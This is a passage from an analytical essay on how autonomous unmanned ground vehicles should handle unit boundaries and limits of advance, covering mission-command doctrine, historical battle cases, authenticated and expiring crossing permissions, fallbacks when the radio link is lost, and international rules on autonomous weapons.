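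If the radio works well enough for A Company to confirm this, A Company can usually also consent to the crossing, and the vehicle then breaks no rule. If the enemy is jamming the radio, nobody can warn A Company, and the second premise applies in full. A vehicle might therefore reasonably cross on its own decision only in a fairly narrow set of cases, such as when it can reach the neighbor but not its own commander, or when it has time to send a warning but not to wait for an answer.

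Crossing a limit of advance is harder to coordinate, because there may be no neighboring unit beyond it to call. The gunners and pilots who need the warning may answer to several headquarters, and the vehicle may have no direct link to any of them.

### Guessing what the commander would say

There is little evidence on the third premise. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether current software can tell when a commander would approve a crossing. The combat record in Ukraine doesn't provide evidence either, because people drive practically all UGVs there and make these decisions themselves. Noone reports that machine vision struggles on churned-up ground, but that is a problem with finding a path, and software could get much better at it without getting better at applying a commander's intent.

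So the premise is unproven rather than false. Testers could give the software the overlay, the intent and the messages that arrived before decisions in past exercises, then compare its answers with those of the officers who wrote the orders. Lieutenants should take the same test, because human judgment is the realistic alternative and it is uneven too. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, Olexiy Severin, whose company makes a Ukrainian UGV, says that drone pilots train on simulators but UGV operators have nothing similar.

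How accurate the software needs to be depends on how often crossing is right. Suppose that vehicles consider crossing 1,000 times and their commanders would approve 50 of those crossings. The software recognizes 40 of the 50. Each good crossing gains one unit of benefit over halting, and each bad one costs ten, because it endangers other people. The 40 good crossings are worth 40 units, so four bad ones cancel them out. The highest error rate at which the software still does no worse than the fixed rule is

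(0.05 × 0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.95 × 10) = 0.42 percent,

or about one mistake in every 240 cases in which the commander would refuse.

If vehicles may consider crossing only in situations where commanders would approve half the time, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 8 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Software that would be dangerous with general permission to cross boundaries might be good enough for one narrow exception, such as letting a UGV carry a casualty to a dressing station just over the boundary once A Company has acknowledged its warning.

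### The case from mission command

The strongest case for letting vehicles cross the line comes from mission command, the US Army's approach to command. Commanders tell subordinates what result they want and why, and leave them to decide how to get it. The Army's doctrine on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), makes disciplined initiative a duty. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize it no longer fits the situation, then act on their own to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can.

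Under the doctrine, subordinates weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting the timing of the whole operation, and consider whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they describe the new situation to their commander and recommend what to do. If they can't reach the commander, or waiting would lose a brief opportunity, they must depart from their orders. If they aren't sure whether to call or act, they should act, as long as they stay within the intent.

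For a UGV, this is a serious objection to the fixed rule. Officers draw lines before the battle, using guesses about the enemy, and the enemy tries to make those guesses wrong. The line is therefore most likely to be in the wrong place when things are going badly, as the 70 Easting was for Eagle Troop. Halting can also get people killed. *ADP 6-0* quotes a 1941 manual under which inaction deserves harsher criticism than an error of judgment. The 2022 edition of the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* tells units to expect only intermittent communications, so a vehicle that always has to ask before crossing will often be unable to reach anyone. An enemy with good jammers could stop a whole force of such vehicles at their own control measures.

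*FM 3-0* illustrates the point with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky led American dive bombers to where he expected the Japanese carriers, but they were not there. Although he was low on fuel and beyond radio range of his ship, he kept searching, spotted a destroyer and followed it to the fleet. His bombers and another squadron fatally damaged three carriers. An aircraft programmed to return home from the last point on its route would not have found them.

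The same account shows the risk. Lieutenant Commander John Waldron thought his group was on the wrong heading, so he broke away with his torpedo squadron. He was right and found the fleet, but he had no fighter cover and the Japanese shot down all his aircraft. The manual credits both men with the victory and acknowledges that McClusky's attack coincided with the other squadron's by chance. Neither man flew into an area that friendly guns were about to shell, so the example is little help in judging the danger to neighbors.

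Disciplined initiative also includes passing up some opportunities. Two days before 73 Easting, McMaster's scouts saw ten Iraqi soldiers running away from a position his troop had just destroyed. McMaster decided not to chase them, because his task was to guard the area and prepare for the next day's attack. A vehicle that could recognize opportunities but not weigh them against its task would have chased them.

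The doctrine also attaches conditions to this freedom. Commanders delegate more to subordinates who have proven competent, and they come to trust them through shared training and experience. According to the U.S. Army, commanders of neighboring units must also trust one another so that they can adjust when one of them departs from the plan. *FM 3-0* warns that ill-advised initiative can do serious harm when the timing between units is critical. Commanders often set boundaries and limits of advance because that timing is critical.

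No autonomous UGV has yet met those conditions, although a long record of tests and exercises might eventually show that one is competent. Until then, mission command better supports drawing fewer lines than letting vehicles violate them. *ADP 6-0* already tells officers to draw their graphics for the greatest possible flexibility. If a battalion would accept a UGV crossing a line without permission, it should consider making that line an ordinary phase line.

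### 73 Easting under three policies

Suppose an autonomous vehicle had replaced McMaster's tank at the front of Eagle Troop, with people still deciding when it fired. At 4:22 p.m. it is level with the first row of Iraqi tanks at the 70 Easting, its limit of advance. The tanks straight ahead are burning, but others to the south are still fighting. Another 17 are parked two kilometers farther east, out of sight. The vehicle could follow one of three policies.

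| Policy | What the vehicle must know | What its neighbors suffer if the policy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the limit | Its position and its stopping distance | The tanks behind lose their leader, and the Iraqi reserve gets time to organize against them and Iron Troop |
| Withdraw to cover behind the limit | Where the cover is, whether the way back is clear of mines, and who is following | Vehicles coming up behind may collide with it or take it for an Iraqi, and troops still fighting lose its support |
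| Continue in contact | What friendly artillery and aircraft will hit beyond the limit, where the neighbors are and what they have heard, and where to stop | Gunners must cancel missions, Iron Troop may exchange fire with it by mistake, and the regiment may have to rescue it |

Halting requires the least information but leaves the vehicle exposed to attack. According to McMaster, some Iraqi infantry lay in their bunkers or played dead, then jumped up behind the American tanks with rocket-propelled grenades. A vehicle stopped at the 70 Easting would have been an easy target for them.

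Withdrawing would have been difficult here. The nearest cover was probably the slight rise the troop had just driven over, about 1.4 kilometers back. McMaster's driver had slowed to about 20 kilometers an hour to weave between mines, and at that speed the return would have taken more than four minutes. He had also kept the tank's thick front armor toward the most dangerous Iraqi tank. A withdrawing vehicle would have had to do the same in reverse or expose its thinner rear armor. The scouts' Bradleys were following the tanks and firing machine guns at the infantry around them, so the vehicle would also have been driving into the Bradleys' fire.

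Continuing the attack worked, but it depended on information that no vehicle sensor could have supplied, such as Iron Troop's halt and the artillery fire that the troop's own officer had requested ahead of the advance. People also had to deal with the consequences. Mines had delayed Ghost Troop's southern scouts, leaving a gap between the two troops when Eagle stopped. McMaster sent scouts north to close it, and together with Ghost's scouts they met and destroyed three Iraqi tanks at close range. A vehicle programmed only to keep attacking would have left Ghost Troop to find those tanks by itself.

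The best policy depends on whether the vehicle is alone. A lone scout UGV at the 70 Easting should withdraw along its own tracks if they are clear, and otherwise halt, even if that means losing it. It has no crew to save, and wrongly crossing the limit could hurt the crews of other vehicles. A UGV in formation with McMaster's tanks should probably stay with them. McMaster had decided to go on and his executive officer was telling headquarters, so the vehicle would not have been crossing the limit on its own judgment. If it had stopped there, it would have left a gap in the wedge and an obstacle in front of the Bradleys. The vehicle could stay with the tanks only if its orders tied it to the formation rather than to the line.

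### Halts that an enemy can predict

If a vehicle always stops at the same kind of place, the enemy can predict where it will stop and plan for it. When a line follows a canal or road that soldiers can easily recognize, the enemy can easily recognize it too. After watching two or three UGVs stop short of a canal, an enemy mortar crew could aim at that stretch of bank and wait for the next one. The enemy could also cause a halt by dragging a wreck across a track that runs beside a boundary, if the only way around the wreck is on the neighbor's side.

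People are also predictable. The Iraqis at 73 Easting had fortified a village, expecting the Americans to go around it, and put about 30 tanks on the far side. Eagle Troop did go around it, but surprise and speed got it through. A witness quoted by Euromaidan Press said some operators in Ukraine had sent supply UGVs along the same route for half a year, as though inviting FPV drones to destroy them.

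Combat reports don't yet show how dangerous a halt is, and none seems to describe a UGV that the enemy destroyed because it had stopped at a control measure. The closest case is in the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). Russian operators had moved a UGV with an automatic grenade launcher onto flat ground near Ukrainian positions, hoping for a chance to fire. A Ukrainian drone crew spotted it, and FPV drones destroyed it. The UGV was probably waiting when the crew found it, but the corps doesn't say whether it was standing still.

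One case suggests, however, that a UGV can survive in one place if others watch over it and it can shoot back. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that in 2025 a Ukrainian UGV with a heavy machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, and was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours. Small Wars Journal notes that drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to a remote operator. A UGV stranded at a boundary would lack that help, and an unarmed supply vehicle that has lost its link could not count on being watched over or defend itself.

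*FM 3-0* told soldiers in 2022 to assume that the enemy was always observing them. The Army revised the manual in March 2025 to reflect the persistent threat from drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour from 5 kilometers away arrives in three minutes. A UGV moving at 5 meters per second could cover 900 meters in that time. The planner should therefore choose a hiding place before the vehicle reaches the line, and vary the choice from trip to trip. The hiding places can all be on permitted ground, so using them breaks no rule.

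An enemy can also exploit an exception that lets the vehicle cross. If UGVs may continue past the limit while in contact, a few shots from the far bank of the canal could draw one into an ambush or under friendly shells. An exception is safer if it depends on something the enemy can't easily fake, such as an authenticated message from the platoon that needs help.

A halted vehicle is also in danger from its own side. The engineers in 1991 had fixed a light to a pole on their carrier, as their division required, so that friendly troops would recognize it at night. They were supposed to switch the light on when the vehicle was moving. GAO found that the light was off that night because the carrier had broken down.

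## Who may move a line or permit a crossing

When a UGV halts at a boundary in view of the enemy, someone with the right authority must decide quickly whether to let it cross or move the line. The officer who can permit the crossing often lacks the authority to move the line, which may rest with an officer several headquarters away. The enemy may also jam the radio while they are talking.

### Who has the authority

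The headquarters that drew a line can change it. Subordinate units can't, although they can add stricter lines inside their own areas. An adjacent unit can agree to a crossing without moving the boundary, but only over ground it controls. If the battalion has closed the northern half of the wood because mortars will shell it, A Company can't let B Company's UGV in there.

Only the headquarters that set a limit of advance can make an exception to it. At 73 Easting the corps set the limit, so under this rule neither the squadron nor the regiment could have released Eagle Troop from it.

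| Line | Who can move it | Who can permit one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between A and B Companies | Battalion | A Company or the battalion |
| Limit of advance set by the battalion | Battalion | Battalion |
| Limit of advance that is also a forward boundary | The headquarters that drew it | The same headquarters, once the owner of the far side agrees |
| Phase line with an order to hold | The headquarters that drew it | The headquarters that ordered the hold |

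The right-hand column is an interpretation, because US doctrine doesn't spell out who may approve a movement across each kind of line.

Authority belongs to a post rather than a person. If A Company's captain is wounded, the lieutenant who takes over can give the same consent. The vehicle's software therefore needs a list of posts and what each may approve, and somebody has to update that list when one headquarters hands over to another.

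### A crossing step by step

Suppose the supply UGV at the flooded ford asks to use the 200 meters of A Company's ground that would take it around the stream. A digital version of the radio call could work like this:

1. **Request.** At 08:00 the UGV sends B Company's headquarters the strip it wants to use, its entry and exit points, and the time it needs. B Company approves and forwards the request.
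2. **Consent.** An officer in A Company checks the strip for mines, other traffic and planned fire, and agrees at 08:04.
3. **Notice.** A Company informs its gunners, the battalion and any mortar crews who might fire into the strip. By 08:08 they have all acknowledged.
4. **Permission.** A Company sends the UGV an authenticated message that names the vehicle and the strip, with a start time of 08:10 and an expiry of 08:25.
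5. **Crossing.** The UGV checks the message, enters after 08:10 and leaves before 08:25.
6. **Closing.** The UGV reports that it is clear, and A Company passes this on to everyone it notified.

The notice has precedents. Under *FM 3-90*, staffs have to coordinate with a unit in an infiltration lane before any air or artillery attack that would affect the lane. A headquarters may also put a restrictive fire area around friendly troops ahead of the front line to limit what gunners can fire there without checking first.

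To authenticate the permission, A Company's computer uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the message. The UGV carries a matching public key, which it can use to check the signature but not to forge one. If anyone changes a single digit of the coordinates, the check fails.

The vehicle must check more than a message's signature. The enemy could record a genuine permission and broadcast it again the next day, so each message also needs a serial number and a time, and the vehicle must reject any number it has already used. It must then compare the signer with its data record for the line, so that it rejects, for example, a genuine message from C Company permitting entry to A Company's wood.

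### Losing each message in turn

The damage from a lost message depends on which one it is.

| Lost message | Result |
|---|---|
| Request | A Company hears nothing, and the UGV waits |
| A Company's consent, on its way to B Company | B Company doesn't know whether to expect a permission, and may ask again |
| Notice to the gunners | The gunners would not expect the UGV, so A Company must not send the permission |
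| The gunners' acknowledgment | The gunners know, but A Company can't be sure of it and holds the permission back |
| Permission | The UGV waits, while the gunners hold their fire for a vehicle that isn't coming |
| Cancellation | The UGV drives into ground that A Company now wants to shell |
| Report that the UGV is clear | The gunners go on holding their fire over an empty strip |

Most of these failures cause delay, because A Company notifies its gunners before it sends the permission. If it sent the permission first and the notice was lost, the gunners could shoot the UGV. Delay can also be dangerous, because gunners who expect a friendly vehicle at 08:10 may hesitate when an enemy one appears.

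No such ordering helps with the cancellation. A Company can send it several times. If it sends five copies and each has a 70 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. But this assumes the copies fail independently, and a jammer that blocks one will probably block the next four.

### The two generals problem

More acknowledgments don't remove the doubt either. In the standard illustration, which the computer scientist Jim Gray named in 1978, two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may catch them.

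The first general sends "attack at dawn." He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a reply. But the second general doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and the first won't attack without it. If the first general acknowledges the reply, he doesn't know whether his acknowledgment arrived.

No scheme can fix this, however many messengers it uses. If one did, the generals would always attack together or not at all, and would attack if every messenger got through. The sender of the last messenger gets no answer, so he attacks whether or not the messenger arrives. The other general must then do the same, or the scheme would sometimes send one of them out alone. The scheme would therefore work without the last messenger. The same argument removes the messenger before him, and so on until none are left. The generals would then have to attack together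 without ever having agreed to, which contradicts the setup.

Suppose the battalion wants to give A Company a strip of ground that B Company's UGV has been using. It sends the UGV the new boundary, and the UGV acknowledges. When the acknowledgment arrives, the battalion can be sure that the UGV has the new line. But the UGV can't confirm that its acknowledgment arrived, so it can't determine whether the battalion is ready to go ahead. If the battalion replies to confirm, it can't be sure that the UGV received the reply. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one can't confirm that it arrived.

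This rules out a guaranteed simultaneous switch, but the battalion doesn't need one. It can take the strip away from the UGV, wait for an acknowledgment that the vehicle is out, and only then give the strip to A Company. If a message gets lost, the strip stays empty. That may let an enemy patrol through, but it keeps A Company's gunners and B Company's UGV from both operating as if the strip were assigned to them.

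### Widening and narrowing

That order works because losing a message that widens a vehicle's area is safer than losing one that narrows it. When the corps moved the 2nd Armored Cavalry's limit from the 60 Easting to the 70 Easting, a vehicle that missed the message would have stopped ten kilometers short of the new limit. The others would have had to go on without it, but it would still have been on permitted ground.

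Suppose instead that the battalion pulls B Company's limit of advance back from the canal to a hedge 300 meters nearer the farm, so that artillery can shell the near bank. A scout UGV on that bank doesn't receive the message. It is now beyond the new limit, but its runtime monitor doesn't react because its overlay still shows the old one.

Many changes widen one unit's area and narrow another's. If the battalion moves a boundary 200 meters south, A Company gains the strip that B Company loses. A Company can safely miss the message for a while, but B Company can't, because its vehicles might still enter the strip.

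"Safe" here means safe for the neighbors and for anyone relying on the old line, but not necessarily for the vehicle. If the battalion opens an escape route through A Company's ground as enemy tanks close in, a vehicle that misses the message may be destroyed.

A vehicle that receives no message can't distinguish a lost update from an unchanged line. A fixed schedule helps with this. According to *FM 3-90*, units update their control measures by the timelines or procedures that higher headquarters sets, and a division's artillery headquarters normally sets regular times for updates to fire measures. If a battalion sent its UGVs an update every hour on the hour, even when nothing had changed, a vehicle that had received nothing by five past could treat its overlay as possibly out of date. It would still need an instruction on what to do in that case.

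### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission lets a vehicle use the ground until a set time. After that, the ground is forbidden unless a new message has extended the permission, so the vehicle defaults to the safe choice if no message arrives. Computer scientists call this a lease.

Suppose the battalion lets the scout UGV use the strip between the hedge and the canal for 15 minutes at a time, and renews the permission every five minutes. The renewal at 09:10 lasts until 09:25. At 09:12 the battalion decides to shell the near bank, but enemy jamming blocks the cancellation. The battalion stops renewing the permission and waits. A working UGV will be behind the hedge by 09:25, even though it has received no message since 09:10.

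For this to work, "expires at 09:25" has to mean "be out by 09:25." The hedge is 300 meters away, or one minute at 5 meters per second, so the UGV has to leave the canal by 09:24. Clock error is a smaller problem than position error. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts less than two seconds a day, so the UGV can set its clock before leaving and doesn't need satellite time. It shouldn't let a satellite signal reset the clock on the way, because a spoofer could turn the clock back and make the UGV treat an expired permission as valid.

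Expiry doesn't prove that the vehicle has left. A UGV with a broken track will still be on the bank at 09:25, and so will any casualty on board. Before the guns fire, somebody should either have a report that the UGV is clear or decide that shelling the bank is worth the risk of hitting it.

The main drawback arises during long jamming. The scout UGV can miss renewals for about nine minutes before it has to move, even if the link drops just before a renewal is due. If the enemy jams the radio for two hours, the UGV leaves the canal long before the jamming ends, and so does every other vehicle with the same kind of permission. An enemy who worked out the interval could jam the link, wait fifteen minutes and approach an unwatched canal.

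A two-hour permission would outlast most of the jamming, but the artillery might have to wait two hours to use the bank. Long trips make the problem worse. The UGV that fetched a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026 was out for 12 hours. If its whole route had depended on 15-minute permissions, it would have needed 48 in a row, and one long gap could have stranded it with the casualty aboard.

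A battalion can limit this drawback by using short permissions only where it might need the ground back quickly. The middle of B Company's area is unlikely to change hands, so a vehicle there can rely on the overlay it left with. Renewal may also be unnecessary if the plan already sets a time. If the shelling starts at 10:00, a single message can give permission until 09:55.

### What the vehicle does when the link drops

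Expiry determines where a vehicle may not stay, but the vehicle still needs a fallback instruction for what to do once the link is lost.

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it works well for short gaps in the signal. Its weakness on the ground is that a UGV that stops behind a hill blocking the signal will never get the signal back. The UGV may also block the track for whatever is behind it.

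The vehicle can avoid this by returning along its own tracks. Often it only has to go back a few hundred meters, to the last place where it had a connection. Backtracking is less useful against a jammer that covers the whole valley. A UGV that goes all the way home also approaches friendly positions from the enemy's direction, and the gunners there may not be expecting it. Its permission to use ground on the way may also have run out.

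Continuing makes sense if the vehicle's permissions cover the rest of its route and the load is urgent, such as a wounded soldier being taken to a dressing station. It is the riskiest choice if a headquarters might have narrowed the vehicle's area in the meantime.

Finally, the UGV could follow an alternative that everyone approved in advance. A Company could agree in the morning that if the ford is flooded and the link is down, the UGV may use a marked track through the wood between 10:00 and 11:00. Under *FM 3-90*, units due to link up already choose alternate meeting points in case enemy action brings them together somewhere else. The drawback is that A Company's gunners have to be careful around the track for the full hour, even if no UGV comes. Officers can prepare a few such alternatives, but not one for every obstacle the UGV might meet.

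These fallbacks work better in sequence than alone. A supply UGV might stop for two minutes, return to its last point of contact, and take the approved alternative if it still had no link at the alternative's start time. A scout might return home at that point instead. The choice depends on the task, so the order should state it.

The evidence on what fielded UGVs do when they lose their link is indirect. A remotely driven vehicle that can't steer itself can't return or follow an alternative, so most Ukrainian UGVs presumably stop. The operators near Pokrovsk lost contact only briefly, which shows little about what happens over hours of jamming. The Khartiia corps' autonomous vehicle could probably have continued through a gap in contact, but its mission didn't test this. Ukrainian units seem to have put more effort into keeping the link, mainly through Starlink, than into replacing it.

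### Rules that name an area

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If a system can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This is much like an expiring permission, with an area, a time and a fallback.

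The directive was apparently still in force in July 2026, since Tan (2026) argued that month for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. A group of governmental experts worked on a draft of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, included limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, along with a responsible chain of command. The experts had agreed on its wording only provisionally, and no part would be final until they had agreed on everything.

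Later texts have superseded that draft. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists another rolling text from June 2026, two drafts of the final report, and the final version, which the experts adopted by consensus on September 4. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the final report heavily watered down. The December wording on geography is therefore evidence of what states were considering, not what they agreed to.

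Even the agreed text may carry little legal weight. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

Early in the week of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and according to Løvold, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate." By early Saturday, November 21, "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Løvold plainly favors a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*,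 also reports that the diplomats failed to agree on a mandate for binding rules. The CCW therefore has no rule that limits an autonomous weapon to a geographic area, and no deadline for adopting one.

Both the directive and the UN texts govern the use of force, not driving. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A supply UGV that chooses its own route around a bog doesn't fit that description, even if it strays far off course.

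A scout UGV is a harder case because it carries no weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final report covers weapons and components "operating together." As EJIL: Talk! points out, a sensor could fall within this wording simply because its data might feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. The scout's cameras at the canal might then count as part of a weapon system and need a legal review. There would still be no international rule about where its driving software must stop the vehicle.

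An armed UGV needs separate records of where it may drive and where it may engage, because the two areas may differ. A single polygon used for both could be wrong for at least one of them.

### Who answers for an unauthorized crossing

A vehicle can't be held responsible for anything. In its March 2026 coverage of the Geneva talks, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals rather than on machines. The states in those talks seem to agree on this point. In its statement *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability can't be transferred to machines.

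Driving across a friendly boundary doesn't in itself break the law of war. It is a breach of orders, which the army deals with internally. Under a long-standing US Army rule, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, so B Company's commander answers for the UGV in A Company's wood whatever the cause. This doesn't mean that the commander is to blame. Blame depends on what went wrong:

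- If a remote driver crossed a line that was on the screen, the driver answers for it.
- If a staff officer sent the vehicle out with an old overlay, that officer and whoever should have checked it do.
- If the vehicle had a correct overlay and a good position but its software ignored the line, the question goes to the manufacturer and to the officials who tested and accepted the vehicle.
- If A Company gave permission without informing its gunners, the vehicle's crossing was authorized, and A Company answers for the missing notice.

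Responsibility is hardest to assign when software that passed its tests makes an error nobody foresaw. Some states at the talks in Geneva want new rules because they think existing law leaves accountability gaps in such cases, while Russia and the United States say existing law is enough. The gap is probably narrower for a crossing than for an unlawful killing. A criminal court generally has to find that a person had a guilty state of mind, but an army can hold a commander to account for a bad decision to send the vehicle, for example when the commander knew the link would fail and set no fallback.

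Investigators need records to sort out these cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep a requirement that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable. A UGV that only drives could meet a similar standard by logging its overlay version, its estimated position and error, and every signed message it received. If the log contains A Company's permission but A Company's records contain no acknowledgment from the gunners, investigators can start with the officer who didn't wait for the acknowledgment before sending the permission.
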